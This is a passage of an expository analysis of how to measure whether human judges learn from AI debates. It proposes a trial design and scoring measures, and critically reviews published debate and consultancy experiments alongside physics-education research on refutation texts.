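| Far transfer | Bacteria can make a vitamin they need in two ways, and an antibiotic blocks one of them. Which of these four strains will die? | The one in which the other way is already broken |

Near transfer means applying what one has learned to a similar problem, and far transfer means applying it to a problem that looks quite different. The antibiotic question tests far transfer because it isn't about cancer or DNA, but a judge who understood why the drug kills only some cells could answer it with the same reasoning. Another far-transfer question could test whether the judge learned from the opponent's criticism of the trial. For example, the judge might read that 70% of people who drank a herbal tea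 recovered from a cold within a week, and be asked for the most important missing information, which is what percentage of people recover in a week without the tea.

The boundary between near and far questions is not sharp, so researchers should classify the questions before they see any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a question "far" because judges did well on it.

### Running the trial

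A full trial could have seven steps:

1. Judges take a multiple-choice test on the subject, then give a first verdict on the debated question and say how confident they are.
2. A computer assigns each judge at random to read a debate, to read one of several comparison texts or to read nothing.
3. Judges who have a text read it, for the same number of minutes in every group.
4. With the text still in view, judges give their verdict and confidence again. The researchers don't reveal the correct answer.
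5. The text disappears, and judges take an unaided test with new questions, including near and far transfer, and write their explanation.
6. Three or four weeks later, they take another unaided test, again with new questions.
7. The researchers score the tests and tell the judges the correct answer.

The researchers withhold the answer until the end because judges who are told that the drug doesn't work, for example, might learn something they hadn't learned from the debate. The researchers should still tell judges the answer eventually, since some may have come to believe something false about a medical treatment.

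The delayed test is included because people can remember a text for a few minutes without learning much from it. It is also the hardest part to run properly, because judges who take it at home could look up the answers or ask a chatbot. At least some judges should therefore take it under supervision. An examiner could also question judges aloud, although this would be slow.

If judges answer the same questions each time, it would be hard to tell whether their scores improve because of learning or practice. Researchers could write three versions of the test and vary the order, so that a third of the judges start with each version. Even then, judges may learn from the first test what to look for in the text. Researchers can check whether this affects later scores by having some judges skip the first test.

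Scoring the written explanations takes more care. Two scorers who know the subject could give a mark for each point on a checklist, such as the three points in the table's answer about anaemia. They shouldn't know which group a judge was in. Someone else may have to edit the answers first, because a phrase such as "the second debater pointed out" would reveal the group. If the two scorers often disagree, the checklist is too vague.

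The trial would also need several topics, because a debate about one drug might be unusually instructive. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and had each person judge only one debate so that nothing carried over from one debate to the next.

### What to compare a debate with

Judges who score higher after a debate than before it have probably learned something. But they might have learned as much from any text on the subject, so researchers need comparison groups.

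A control group of judges who read nothing shows how much scores rise through practice alone. Debate researchers already use a similar control when they study judges' verdicts. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), for example, compared judgements made with and without arguments, and found that the arguments had no significant effect on how often judges were right.

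The most important comparison is between the debate and a neutral article of the same length that contains the same facts. If people learn as much from the article, the debate taught its judges through its content, not its format. But the two texts can't match exactly when a debater is dishonest, because the debate then contains false statements. An article that omits them has room for more true facts, while one that includes and corrects them gives readers help that judges don't get. The fairest solution is probably to give both texts the same true facts relevant to the test and fill the rest of the article with background that the test doesn't cover.

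Another group could read a single explanation of the correct answer, written by the same AI model that wrote the debates. Comparing this group's test scores with the debate group's would show whether an opponent helps judges learn or distracts them. The two groups' verdicts wouldn't be comparable, because a judge who agreed with every explanation would get every verdict right.

To isolate the effect of rebuttal, some judges could read two one-sided cases, one for each answer, written independently and together as long as the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with AI judges, between full debates and debates with only the opening statements. For three pairings of models, the verdicts agreed on 99.2%, 94.1% and 96.3% of questions, so rebuttals rarely changed the outcome. People could still learn from a rebuttal that doesn't change their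 verdict. For example, a reply about bone marrow could teach a judge why the drug causes anaemia.

Including consultancy would let researchers compare the results with earlier experiments. They should report its test scores separately for advisers who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one. If judges gain 20 points with the first kind of adviser and lose 10 with the second, an average gain of 5 points describes neither group. Consultancy also lets judges ask questions, while the debate judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues only read a finished transcript. People may learn more when they can ask about what confuses them, so a fair comparison would allow questions in both groups or neither.

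### Scoring the test

The simplest measure of learning is the score after the debate minus the score before it. But a judge who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one who starts at 30% can gain 70. Physics education researchers often use normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a group achieved:

*g* = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the group's average scores before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. A group that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has gained half of the 0.60 available, so *g* = 0.5. Richard Hake, who introduced the measure, called anything below 0.3 low and anything above 0.7 high. His categories come from whole physics courses, so they aren't a reasonable standard for a debate that takes a few minutes to read.

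Test scores, like verdicts, include lucky guesses. The earlier correction for two possible answers extends to questions with *c* options:

*k* = (*p* − 1/*c*) / (1 − 1/*c*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *k* is the share that people know. On a four-option test, a score of 25% gives *k* = 0, and a score of 40% gives *k* = 0.2. The correction is crude, because people who don't know the answer can often rule out one or two options. They may also choose a wrong option for a reason. If judges score below 25%, *k* is negative, which suggests that something has misled them.

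The correction does not change normalised gain, because it divides both the improvement and the room for improvement by 1 − 1/*c*, which cancels out.

A more serious problem with normalised gain is that it favours groups who start with higher scores. If novices rise from 20% to 35% and medical students rise from 70% to 85%, both gain 15 points, but *g* is 0.19 for the novices and 0.50 for the medical students. Nissen and colleagues found this bias in data from 4,551 students in 89 American college courses, although Hake had thought the measure was fair to groups with different starting points. The correlation between a course's normalised gain and its average starting score was 0.43.

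Nissen and colleagues recommend Cohen's *d* instead of normalised gain. Cohen's *d* divides the improvement by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and it had no reliable correlation with starting scores. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Nissen and colleagues compared men and women in 43 courses, in nearly all of which the men started with higher scores. Men improved more than women in 33 of the courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's *d*.

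This bias matters less in a randomised trial comparing a debate with an article, because the groups should start with similar scores. It would matter if researchers compared novices with experts, or an easy subject with a hard one. The safest approach is to report the average scores before and after alongside any other measure, and to compare the groups' final scores after adjusting for each judge's starting score.

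A group's measured gain also depends on how researchers take the average. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) describes two methods, which are to average everyone's scores and then calculate the gain, or to calculate each person's gain and then average those. With the second method, one careless judge can distort the result. A judge who falls from 95% to 80% has a normalised gain of −3, enough to cancel out ten judges who each gained 0.3.

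### An invented trial

Suppose that one group reads a debate and another reads an article with the same facts. Each judge gives a verdict between two answers and takes a four-option test before and after. These are invented numbers, not findings:

| | Debate | Article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Verdict accuracy, corrected for guessing | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
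| Test score before | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Test score after | 58% | 55% | 3 points |
| Test score before, corrected for guessing | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Test score after, corrected for guessing | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
| Normalised gain | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Debate led to much better verdicts than reading the article did. After correction for guessing, judges of the debate had a better basis than chance on twice as many questions as the article's readers. But they learned only slightly more. The difference of 3 percentage points on a 20-question test is a little over half a question.

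This could easily happen. Perhaps one debater pointed out that the drug trial had no comparison group, and this was enough to settle most judges' verdicts. The article mentioned the same fact in its fourth paragraph, where few readers saw why it was important. But knowing this might help with only one or two questions on the test.

A rise from 40% to 58% in the debate group's scores would not be enough to conclude that debates teach well, because the article group gained 15 points without a debate. If a group that read nothing also rose from 40% to 43%, the article's real effect was only 12 points.

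Conversely, judges could learn more from the article because it is better organised, yet make worse decisions because nobody challenged its weakest claim.

A small gap in learning is also much harder to detect. Suppose individual test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about 140 judges in each group for verdicts and about 700 for test scores. Adjusting for scores on the first test would reduce the 700, but probably not to 140. Carro and colleagues had 507 human judges across five conditions, or about 100 in each. An experiment of that size could miss a small difference in learning, so "no significant difference" wouldn't mean that debates and articles teach equally well.

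### What can spoil the measurement

If a transcript answers a test question almost word for word, the question tests memory. This is a particular problem with AI debates because each one is different. One debater might explain the link between bone marrow and anaemia, while another copy of the same model, arguing for the same answer, never mentions it. A question asking judges to explain that link would then test recall for some and reasoning for others. Researchers would have to check every transcript against every question and record which transcripts contain which answers. It would also help if the test's writers had no part in producing the texts.

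Sometimes several questions share a hidden cue, so a judge who learns one fact can answer all of them. Carro and colleagues' transfer test may have this weakness. For each topic, they wrote one true general position and one false one, and every specific statement followed one of the two. One false position was that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. A judge might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research, and then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who has learned that supersonic airliners carried passengers can probably answer both questions. The test is a sensible way to find out whether a corrected belief spreads to related claims, which is what Carro and colleagues wanted to know, but passing it requires very little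 understanding of aviation.

Questions about the cancer drug could have the same problem. A judge who decides that the drug is good might choose the most favourable option every time. To prevent this, some correct answers should make the drug look effective, some should make it look harmful, and some should have no bearing on the verdict.

Reading time can also mislead. If people spend six minutes on a debate and three on an article, they may learn more from the debate only because they read it for longer. Fixing the time removes this difference, but also a possible advantage of debate, since an argument may hold people's attention when an article doesn't. One solution is to run the trial both with fixed times, to compare how much each text teaches per minute, and without them, to measure how much people learn when they can stop whenever they like.

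Asking judges how well they understand the subject would be much easier than testing them, but their answers could be badly wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that an explanation can satisfy people and still be scientifically worthless, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives conspiracy theories as an example of poor explanations that produce a strong sense of understanding. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Debaters earn their reward by convincing the judge, so they have an incentive to produce the feeling whether or not the judge understands. Researchers can still collect self-ratings, as long as they compare them with test scores and don't treat them as a measure of learning.

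Prior knowledge affects verdicts as well as tests. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) dealt with this by recording people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 before and after they saw the arguments. This shows how many people changed their minds and in which direction, but not whether they could explain why. Researchers could also invent a drug, so that nobody could know about it beforehand. Even then, a nurse would have more relevant knowledge than an accountant, and would probably find the debate's explanations easier to follow.

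Finally, the researchers have to decide how to handle missing and rushed tests. In the student data that Nissen and colleagues analysed, 42% of students were missing either the test before the course or the one after it. A delayed test of debate judges could lose many people too, and if those who learned least are the least likely to return, the remaining scores will overstate how much the judges learned. Nissen and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically from the rest of the data. They also removed tests that students had finished in under five minutes, reasoning that nobody could have read the questions properly in that time.

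They also discarded final tests from students whose scores had fallen unusually far, because a course seemed unlikely to have made anyone unlearn that much. This filter would be a mistake in a trial of debate, where one debater is usually arguing for a false answer and can make a judge's beliefs worse. Removing the judges whose scores fell the most might mean removing the people whom that debater had misled.

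## What have experiments with human judges of debates shown?

In several experiments, people who judged a debate reached better verdicts than people who questioned a single adviser. This is weak evidence about learning, because most of the experiments ended once the judge gave a verdict on the debated question. Two research teams also took steps to keep judges from carrying knowledge from one question to the next. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing learning in one part of their 2026 experiment, where people read a debate about one question and then answered another.

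### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

The earlier experiments mostly used reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues ran two of them in 2022, testing whether short arguments for opposing answers helped judges answer hard questions about long texts. Judges could skim the text for 90 seconds. In one experiment each side made a single argument, and in the other each side could also reply. The arguments did not make judges significantly more accurate in either experiment.

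One possible reason is that people learn as much from skimming a text as from a few snippets that debaters choose. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but didn't let judges read the text. The texts were old science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, so general knowledge was no help. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop.

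In this experiment, judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a gap that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The researchers also tried GPT-4, then a leading AI model, in the experts' role. With GPT-4, judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a reliable difference. One reason is that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In its consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

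The judges saw very little of each story. The quotes in an average debate covered 3.5% of it, compared with 5.8% in a consultancy. Michael and colleagues consider this promising, because future questions may depend on far more material than a judge could get to know. Their scoring rule also encouraged judges to stop early. A judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. For example, a judge who stopped at 90% after two extra rounds scored −0.25, while one who continued for five extra rounds and reached 95% scored −0.32. It was therefore not worth continuing a debate only to understand the story better.

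In one published transcript, a successful judge had only a patchy grasp of the plot. The question was why Pashkov, the Russian spy the story is about, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater said Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plan, and the other said he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the first round, the judge put 70% on the second answer, which was wrong, and complained that the first debater hadn't mentioned arms, though that debater had quoted a passage about a hidden store of them.

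Two rounds later, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. The judge had worked out that the scapegoating was a late twist, and had noticed that the first debater's quotes came from later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested them. These are sensible reasons, but someone could use the last two without being able to say what happens in the story. The researchers picked this transcript because it was interesting, so it may not be typical.

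Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, because a judge who had already followed one debate might know things that would help with the next. They also list judges' growing familiarity with a topic as a practical problem for collecting verdicts at scale, since a judge should ideally know as little as possible beforehand. This makes sense for a study of verdicts, but the researchers deliberately excluded the learning that Grey and Segerie's textbook counts as a benefit. Fiction is also an odd subject for testing whether learning carries over between debates, because knowing why Pashkov sold the arms doesn't help anyone with a question about a different story.

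Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI models and again hid the text from the judge. Debate made both human and AI judges more accurate, and it worked better when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. That year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained AI debaters against copies of themselves, with AI models as judges. This training also made the judges more accurate, but seeing information from both sides mattered more than rebuttal.

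Carro and colleagues give a related explanation for why debate has helped in some experiments and not in others. They think it helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. If so, judges who can't read the text being debated do learn the facts that the debaters quote from it. But an article could contain the same facts, and none of these experiments included such an article.

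### Changing beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols that carry viruses and bacteria.

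Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then had three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by the AI model GPT-4o, and could ask questions in each round. At the end they judged the claim again. A session took about 11 minutes, and the results cover 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which judges hear from a lone adviser, left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Debate helped both groups of judges by about 7 points, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy to about 56% and raised sceptics' to 64.3%. The improvements given in the abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, differ so much because they compare final scores after debate with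 those after consultancy.

The average for consultancy also combines two opposite effects. It is possible to separate them using the numbers that Rahman and colleagues give for each kind of session:

| Who the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
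| Two debaters | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Judges who heard one correct adviser did much better than judges of a debate. The second debater is useful because people don't know in advance whether an adviser is right. A science teacher already knows the answer, so an experiment in which debate beats consultancy, where the only adviser may be wrong, doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary lesson.

Debate also changed fewer judgements than consultancy, about 26% compared with 37%. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from judges keeping beliefs that were already correct, which is valuable for oversight but involves no new knowledge.

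A judge who switched to the right answer about masks might have learned how well different fabrics filter small particles, or might only have found one debater's citations more impressive. Each person judged several claims, so better first answers from one session to the next could be a sign that they carried over what they had learned. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, had each person judge only one debate to prevent this.

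### Ten technologies

The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each had ten subtopics, which made 100 questions. For each question, the researchers wrote a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. They recruited judges through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and told them not to look anything up. About 690 people took part. The researchers removed those who had rushed or failed an attention check, and some others to balance the groups, which left 507.

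The procedure had five steps:

1. Judges chose between two general statements about the technology, such as whether anyone has built a working quantum computer.
2. They chose between two specific statements about a subtopic and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate about that subtopic, or questioned a consultant about it.
4. They answered an attention check that didn't favour either side.
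5. They chose between two specific statements again and rated their confidence. In one debate group and the consultancy group, these were the same statements as before. In the other debate group, they were about a different subtopic of the same technology.

Two further groups went on to discuss the question after the debate, either with other people or with two AI models. The results for people who judged alone were:

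| | Consultancy | Debate, same question | Debate, new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 | 89 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Judges who went from wrong to right | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| Judges who went from right to wrong | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Average confidence before | 57 | 58 | 53 |
| Average confidence after | 73 | 68 | 57 |

When judges answered the debated question again after the debate, 19 corrected a mistake and only 4 abandoned a right answer. This is the experiment's clearest result for people judging alone, and it remained significant (*p* = .028) after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Consultancy changed more answers, 34 out of 80, but these were split almost equally between corrections and new mistakes, as one would expect if people tend to follow their adviser and the adviser is wrong half the time.

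Even so, the judges still knew little after the debates. They gave 53 right answers out of 92 (57.6%), which is not reliably better than guessing. With two options, a group would get about that score if it knew 15% of the answers and guessed the rest. The group had started below 50% because many judges found the false statements more plausible than the true ones, and the debate's main effect was to remove this disadvantage.

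The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than the two separate results make it look. After the session, the debate group scored about 9 points higher than the consultancy group, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The debate group's gain was 19 points larger, with a rough 95% interval from 2 to 36, but much of that difference comes from the debate group's low starting score.

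Most of the improvement came from judges who started with the false general belief. Of these 45 judges, 9 were right before the debate and 20 afterwards. Among the 47 who started with the true general belief, the number rose from 29 to 33. Carro and colleagues warn that the changes within these smaller groups are not significant. Both groups improved, though, so debate did more than reinforce what people already believed.

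AI judges gave mixed results. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance. These models probably knew many of the answers already, so their results are weak evidence of what people gain from a debate.

### Did the benefit carry over to new questions?

In a study by Carro and colleagues, judges who answered a new question were right 58.4% of the time, and those who answered the debated question were right 57.6% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference and took this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related subtopics.

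Groups of about 90 judges are far too small to show that judges score the same on the debated question as on a new one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.0 points lower on the debated question to 13.3 points higher. An experiment would need roughly 1,700 judges in each group to have a good chance of showing that the scores were within 5 points of each other.

The two groups also had different starting scores, so comparing only their final scores hides the difference in gains. Judges gained 16.3 points on the debated question and about half as much, 7.9 points, on a new one. A rough 95% interval for the difference between these gains runs from −7 to +24 points, so the results don't establish that half the benefit was lost.

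The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% is seven more right answers among 89 people. The final score was not significantly different from guessing, with a *p*-value of 1.0 after correction for multiple tests and about 0.14 without it. Carro and colleagues report the corrected *p*-value beside their claim of transfer, and in their conclusion they write more cautiously that the benefits "appeared to transfer".

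The rise came entirely from people who began with the false general belief:

| General belief at the start | Judges | Right on the first question | Right on the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 48 | 15 (31%) | 23 (48%) |
| True | 41 | 30 (73%) | 29 (71%) |
| All | 89 | 45 (51%) | 52 (58%) |

Some of this change might have happened without a debate. Many of the 48 people had probably guessed when they chose the false general statement. The first specific question came straight afterwards, so they had a reason to choose the answer that matched that statement. If they guessed again on the new question, their score would have moved towards 50% even if they had learned nothing. The experiment had no group that answered both questions without reading a debate, so it couldn't show how large this effect is. By chance, the new questions may also have been a little easier than the first.

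### Learning that the technology exists

Even a reliable improvement is hard to interpret, because each specific statement followed from a general position on the technology. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to argue from the general position on their side and never to assume the opposite one. The rule made sense because AI models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words. But it also meant that the debaters repeatedly argued about whether the technology exists.

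In the debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights, for example, one debater opened by arguing that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who believed the first debater could use that fact to answer other questions about these aircraft.

The questions about quantum computers have the same weakness. One is about what the consulting firm McKinsey expects by 2030. The true statement is that there will be 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers, and the false one is that somebody will build the first. Anyone who has learned from a debate about another subtopic that quantum computers already exist can reject the false statement without knowing anything about McKinsey's forecast or how a quantum computer works.

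In all ten published examples, one for each technology, the true statement is the one that describes the technology as more advanced. A judge could therefore score 100% by always choosing the statement in which scientists have achieved more. Even judges who didn't notice this pattern would score higher if a debate just left them with the impression that technology has come further than they thought. Including some technologies that don't exist yet would show whether this was happening.

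It is possible to calculate how many judges would have had to learn this one fact. Suppose that some of the 48 people changed their minds about whether the technology existed, and then did as well on the new question as the believers had done on the first. If 40% of them did this, the group's accuracy would be

0.31 + 0.40 × (0.73 − 0.31) ≈ 0.48

which is the score they actually got. About 19 people learning one fact each would be enough to explain the whole rise. Carro and colleagues asked about the general belief only at the start, so they can't tell how many people changed their minds about it.

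This problem was smaller in the COVID-19 experiment, because judges' general beliefs were a weaker guide to the specific answers. Believing that masks work, for example, doesn't settle whether cloth masks are as good as surgical ones. Mainstream judges and sceptics therefore had almost the same accuracy before the debates, at 64% and 62%. In the technology experiment's new-question group, where general beliefs were a strong guide, the corresponding scores were 73% and 31%.

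A judge who finds out that quantum computers exist has still learned something. If the improvement is real, people also applied a new fact to a question the debaters hadn't discussed, which is more than repeating the transcript. But the cancer-drug judge in Grey and Segerie's textbook is supposed to learn how the drug works. An equivalent test here would be a question that the general position doesn't help answer, such as why sonic booms are a greater problem over land than over the ocean.

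### How many judges would it take?

A larger experiment could at least establish whether the improvement on new questions is real. Suppose that one group answers without reading a debate and scores 50.6%, and another reads a debate about a different subtopic and scores 58.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

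*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The unrounded scores are 45/89 and 52/89, or 0.5056 and 0.5843, so

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2429) / 0.0787² ≈ 625

The experiment would therefore need about 1,250 people in total. With 89 in each group, it would detect a difference of this size only about 18% of the time, so Carro and colleagues' non-significant result is weak evidence that transfer doesn't happen.

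Comparing each person's answers before and after a debate would take fewer people, around 410 if they switched between right and wrong answers as often as they did in this experiment, but there would be no group without a debate to compare them with. Asking each person more questions would be a better way to reduce the number of people needed. Each judge answered only one new question, with two options, so a judge who guessed had a 50% chance of being right. Ten questions about the same technology would measure what each judge had learned much more precisely, provided that one fact didn't answer all of them.

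Before they began, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people. That calculation was for a medium-sized effect across all five conditions, so it didn't ensure that a single condition would have enough people to detect a rise of 8 points.

### How well did confidence match accuracy?

In the technology experiment, judges' confidence was not a reliable measure of learning, because it could rise even when accuracy did not. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, judges who answered the same question again were more accurate than before, but their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. Those who answered a new question barely became more confident.

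These ratings ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 73 doesn't necessarily mean that a judge expected to be right 73% of the time. Still, more confident judges were right more often. Carro and colleagues combined the judges who answered the debated question again with those who were about to discuss it, and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85.

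Talking to other people after the debate made judges more confident but not more accurate. In the discussion groups, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Majority voting worked at least as well as discussion. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate in threes and took the majority answer, 62.5% of the groups were right, compared with 43.1% before the debate. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%. Voting can improve a verdict without any individual judge learning more.

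Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and considerably worse after consultancies. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

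The judges of the science fiction debates had more practice, and they found out the right answer after each debate. They were still overconfident when they felt most certain. Of the judgements they made with at least 95% confidence, 88% were right.

### Tests that the judges didn't take

Michael and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues measured the effect of debate on judges mainly by the verdict and confidence rating that judges gave afterwards. The researchers did not test what judges remembered weeks later or give them a longer test of the subject. Only Carro and colleagues asked a question that required judges to go beyond the debated claim. It was about a new subtopic, and judges answered it immediately after the debate without having to explain their choice.

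Two of the experiments collected data relevant to judges' understanding. Rahman and colleagues asked judges to write a justification for each final verdict. People who know the subject could score these justifications for correct reasoning, although a judge might only be repeating an argument from the debate. Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each debater had helped them understand the story and whether their understanding had improved as the debate went on. They reported ratings of the debaters' evidence and of how well the debaters answered each other, but not the ratings of understanding. Judges also gave these ratings after seeing the right answer, which could easily have changed how much they thought they had understood.

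Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simpler than the problems for which people would need debate. Judges chose between two factual statements and didn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning. No specialists had checked the statements either. One of the "true" general positions is that 3D printing has made it possible to manufacture human organs, which a specialist would probably want to qualify. The researchers note that more demanding tasks would be more realistic. Such tasks would also give judges more to learn, since there is much more to understand about how a telescope could find a planet than about whether one has.

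## Do people learn a technical subject by watching others argue about it?

Students can learn physics by watching an argument, at least when a teacher has written it for them. In several experiments, students who heard someone make a common mistake and then heard why it was wrong learned more than students who heard only the correct explanation. These experiments tested students on the subject before and after, which most experiments on AI debate do not do. Jurors who hear opposing expert witnesses are more like debate judges, because nobody tells them which expert is right, but the evidence that they learn from the disagreement is much weaker.

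### Physics lessons that include mistakes

Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, randomly gave first-year physics students at the University of Sydney one of four online videos about Newton's first and second laws. All four contained the same correct physics, illustrated with a book pushed across a table, a juggling ball and a toy car on a ramp. They differed in what else they contained:

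- The short lecture gave only the correct explanation.
- The long lecture added interesting facts that the test didn't cover, such as why beginners find it easier to juggle scarves than balls.
- In the refutation, the lecturer also described common mistakes and explained what was wrong with them.
- In the dialogue, a student voiced the same mistakes, and a tutor asked questions until the student saw the problem.

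One of the mistakes is to think that when a juggler throws a ball, the hand gives it an upward force that stays with it and fades until it equals gravity at the top of the throw, after which gravity is the stronger force and the ball falls. In fact, if air resistance is ignored, gravity is the only force on the ball from the moment it leaves the hand. The lecturer in the refutation says this directly and adds that people who make the mistake are confusing force with velocity. In the dialogue, the tutor instead asks why, if the two forces are equal at the top, the ball doesn't keep doing what it's doing there. The student can't answer and starts to doubt whether a hand can push a ball it is no longer touching.

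Students took the same test of 26 multiple-choice questions before and after their video. Nearly all the questions came from standard concept inventories. The videos stated the answers to 12 of the questions, and the other 14 required students to apply the principles to new situations.

| Video | Length (minutes) | Students | Average gain (questions out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 7.0 | 91 | 1.8 |
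| Long lecture | 11.4 | 95 | 2.4 |
| Refutation | 9.6 | 86 | 4.4 |
| Dialogue | 11.4 | 92 | 4.8 |

Compared with the short lecture, the effect sizes were 0.83 standard deviations for the dialogue and 0.79 for the refutation. But those videos were also longer, so the long lecture is a fairer comparison. Against it, the effect sizes are about 0.57 and 0.52, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Muller and colleagues report. That is still a large benefit from a few minutes of wrong ideas and corrections.

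The difference between the dialogue and the refutation was about a third of a question, which could easily be chance. This matters for AI debate because the refutation had only one speaker. The students seem to have benefited from hearing the mistakes and what was wrong with them, with or without a second speaker. The experiment therefore supports including wrong ideas in a lesson, but it doesn't show that two speakers are better than one.

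The students took part unsupervised, at home or on campus, and took the second test straight after the video, so it is unclear how much they remembered a month later. The researchers excluded 314 of the 678 participants, mostly because they hadn't finished, had watched several videos or had rushed the tests. The gains were also small compared with what beginners still had to learn. Students with little previous physics teaching benefited most from hearing the mistakes, but the median score in their stream after the videos, across all four versions, was 23%, or 6 questions out of 26. Most people who judge a debate on a technical subject will probably be closer to these students than to the advanced ones, whose median was 85%.

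### Refutation texts

A refutation text is a written version of the refutation video. It states a common mistaken belief, says explicitly that the belief is wrong, and gives the correct explanation. For example, one might read, "Many people think that antibiotics cure colds. They don't. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics work only against bacteria."

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text with a text on the same scientific topic that didn't refute anything. People who had read a refutation text scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on tests of accurate beliefs, and held inaccurate beliefs less strongly by almost the same amount. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.37 standard deviations is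 about 7 points.

The benefit was similar for open-ended questions, such as essays and short answers, and for multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. This suggests that readers weren't just recognising a correct statement they had recently read. Some studies found larger effects than others, and none of the factors examined (topic, text style, readers' education and the delay before the test) reliably explained the differences. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.53 to 1.26, so although refutation texts usually help, nobody can be confident that a particular one will.

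Some of the comparison texts presented both sides of an issue without refuting either, like a debate that stops after the opening statements. Refutation texts did better than these by 0.55 standard deviations on tests taken after reading, and by 0.34 in the studies that measured change from an earlier test. The advantages of refutation texts over one-sided texts were 0.39 and 0.44 on the same two measures. There were too few studies of two-sided texts for the differences between these figures to be reliable. Still, there is no sign that people learn much just from seeing two views side by side, and they seem to need someone to explain what is wrong with one of them.

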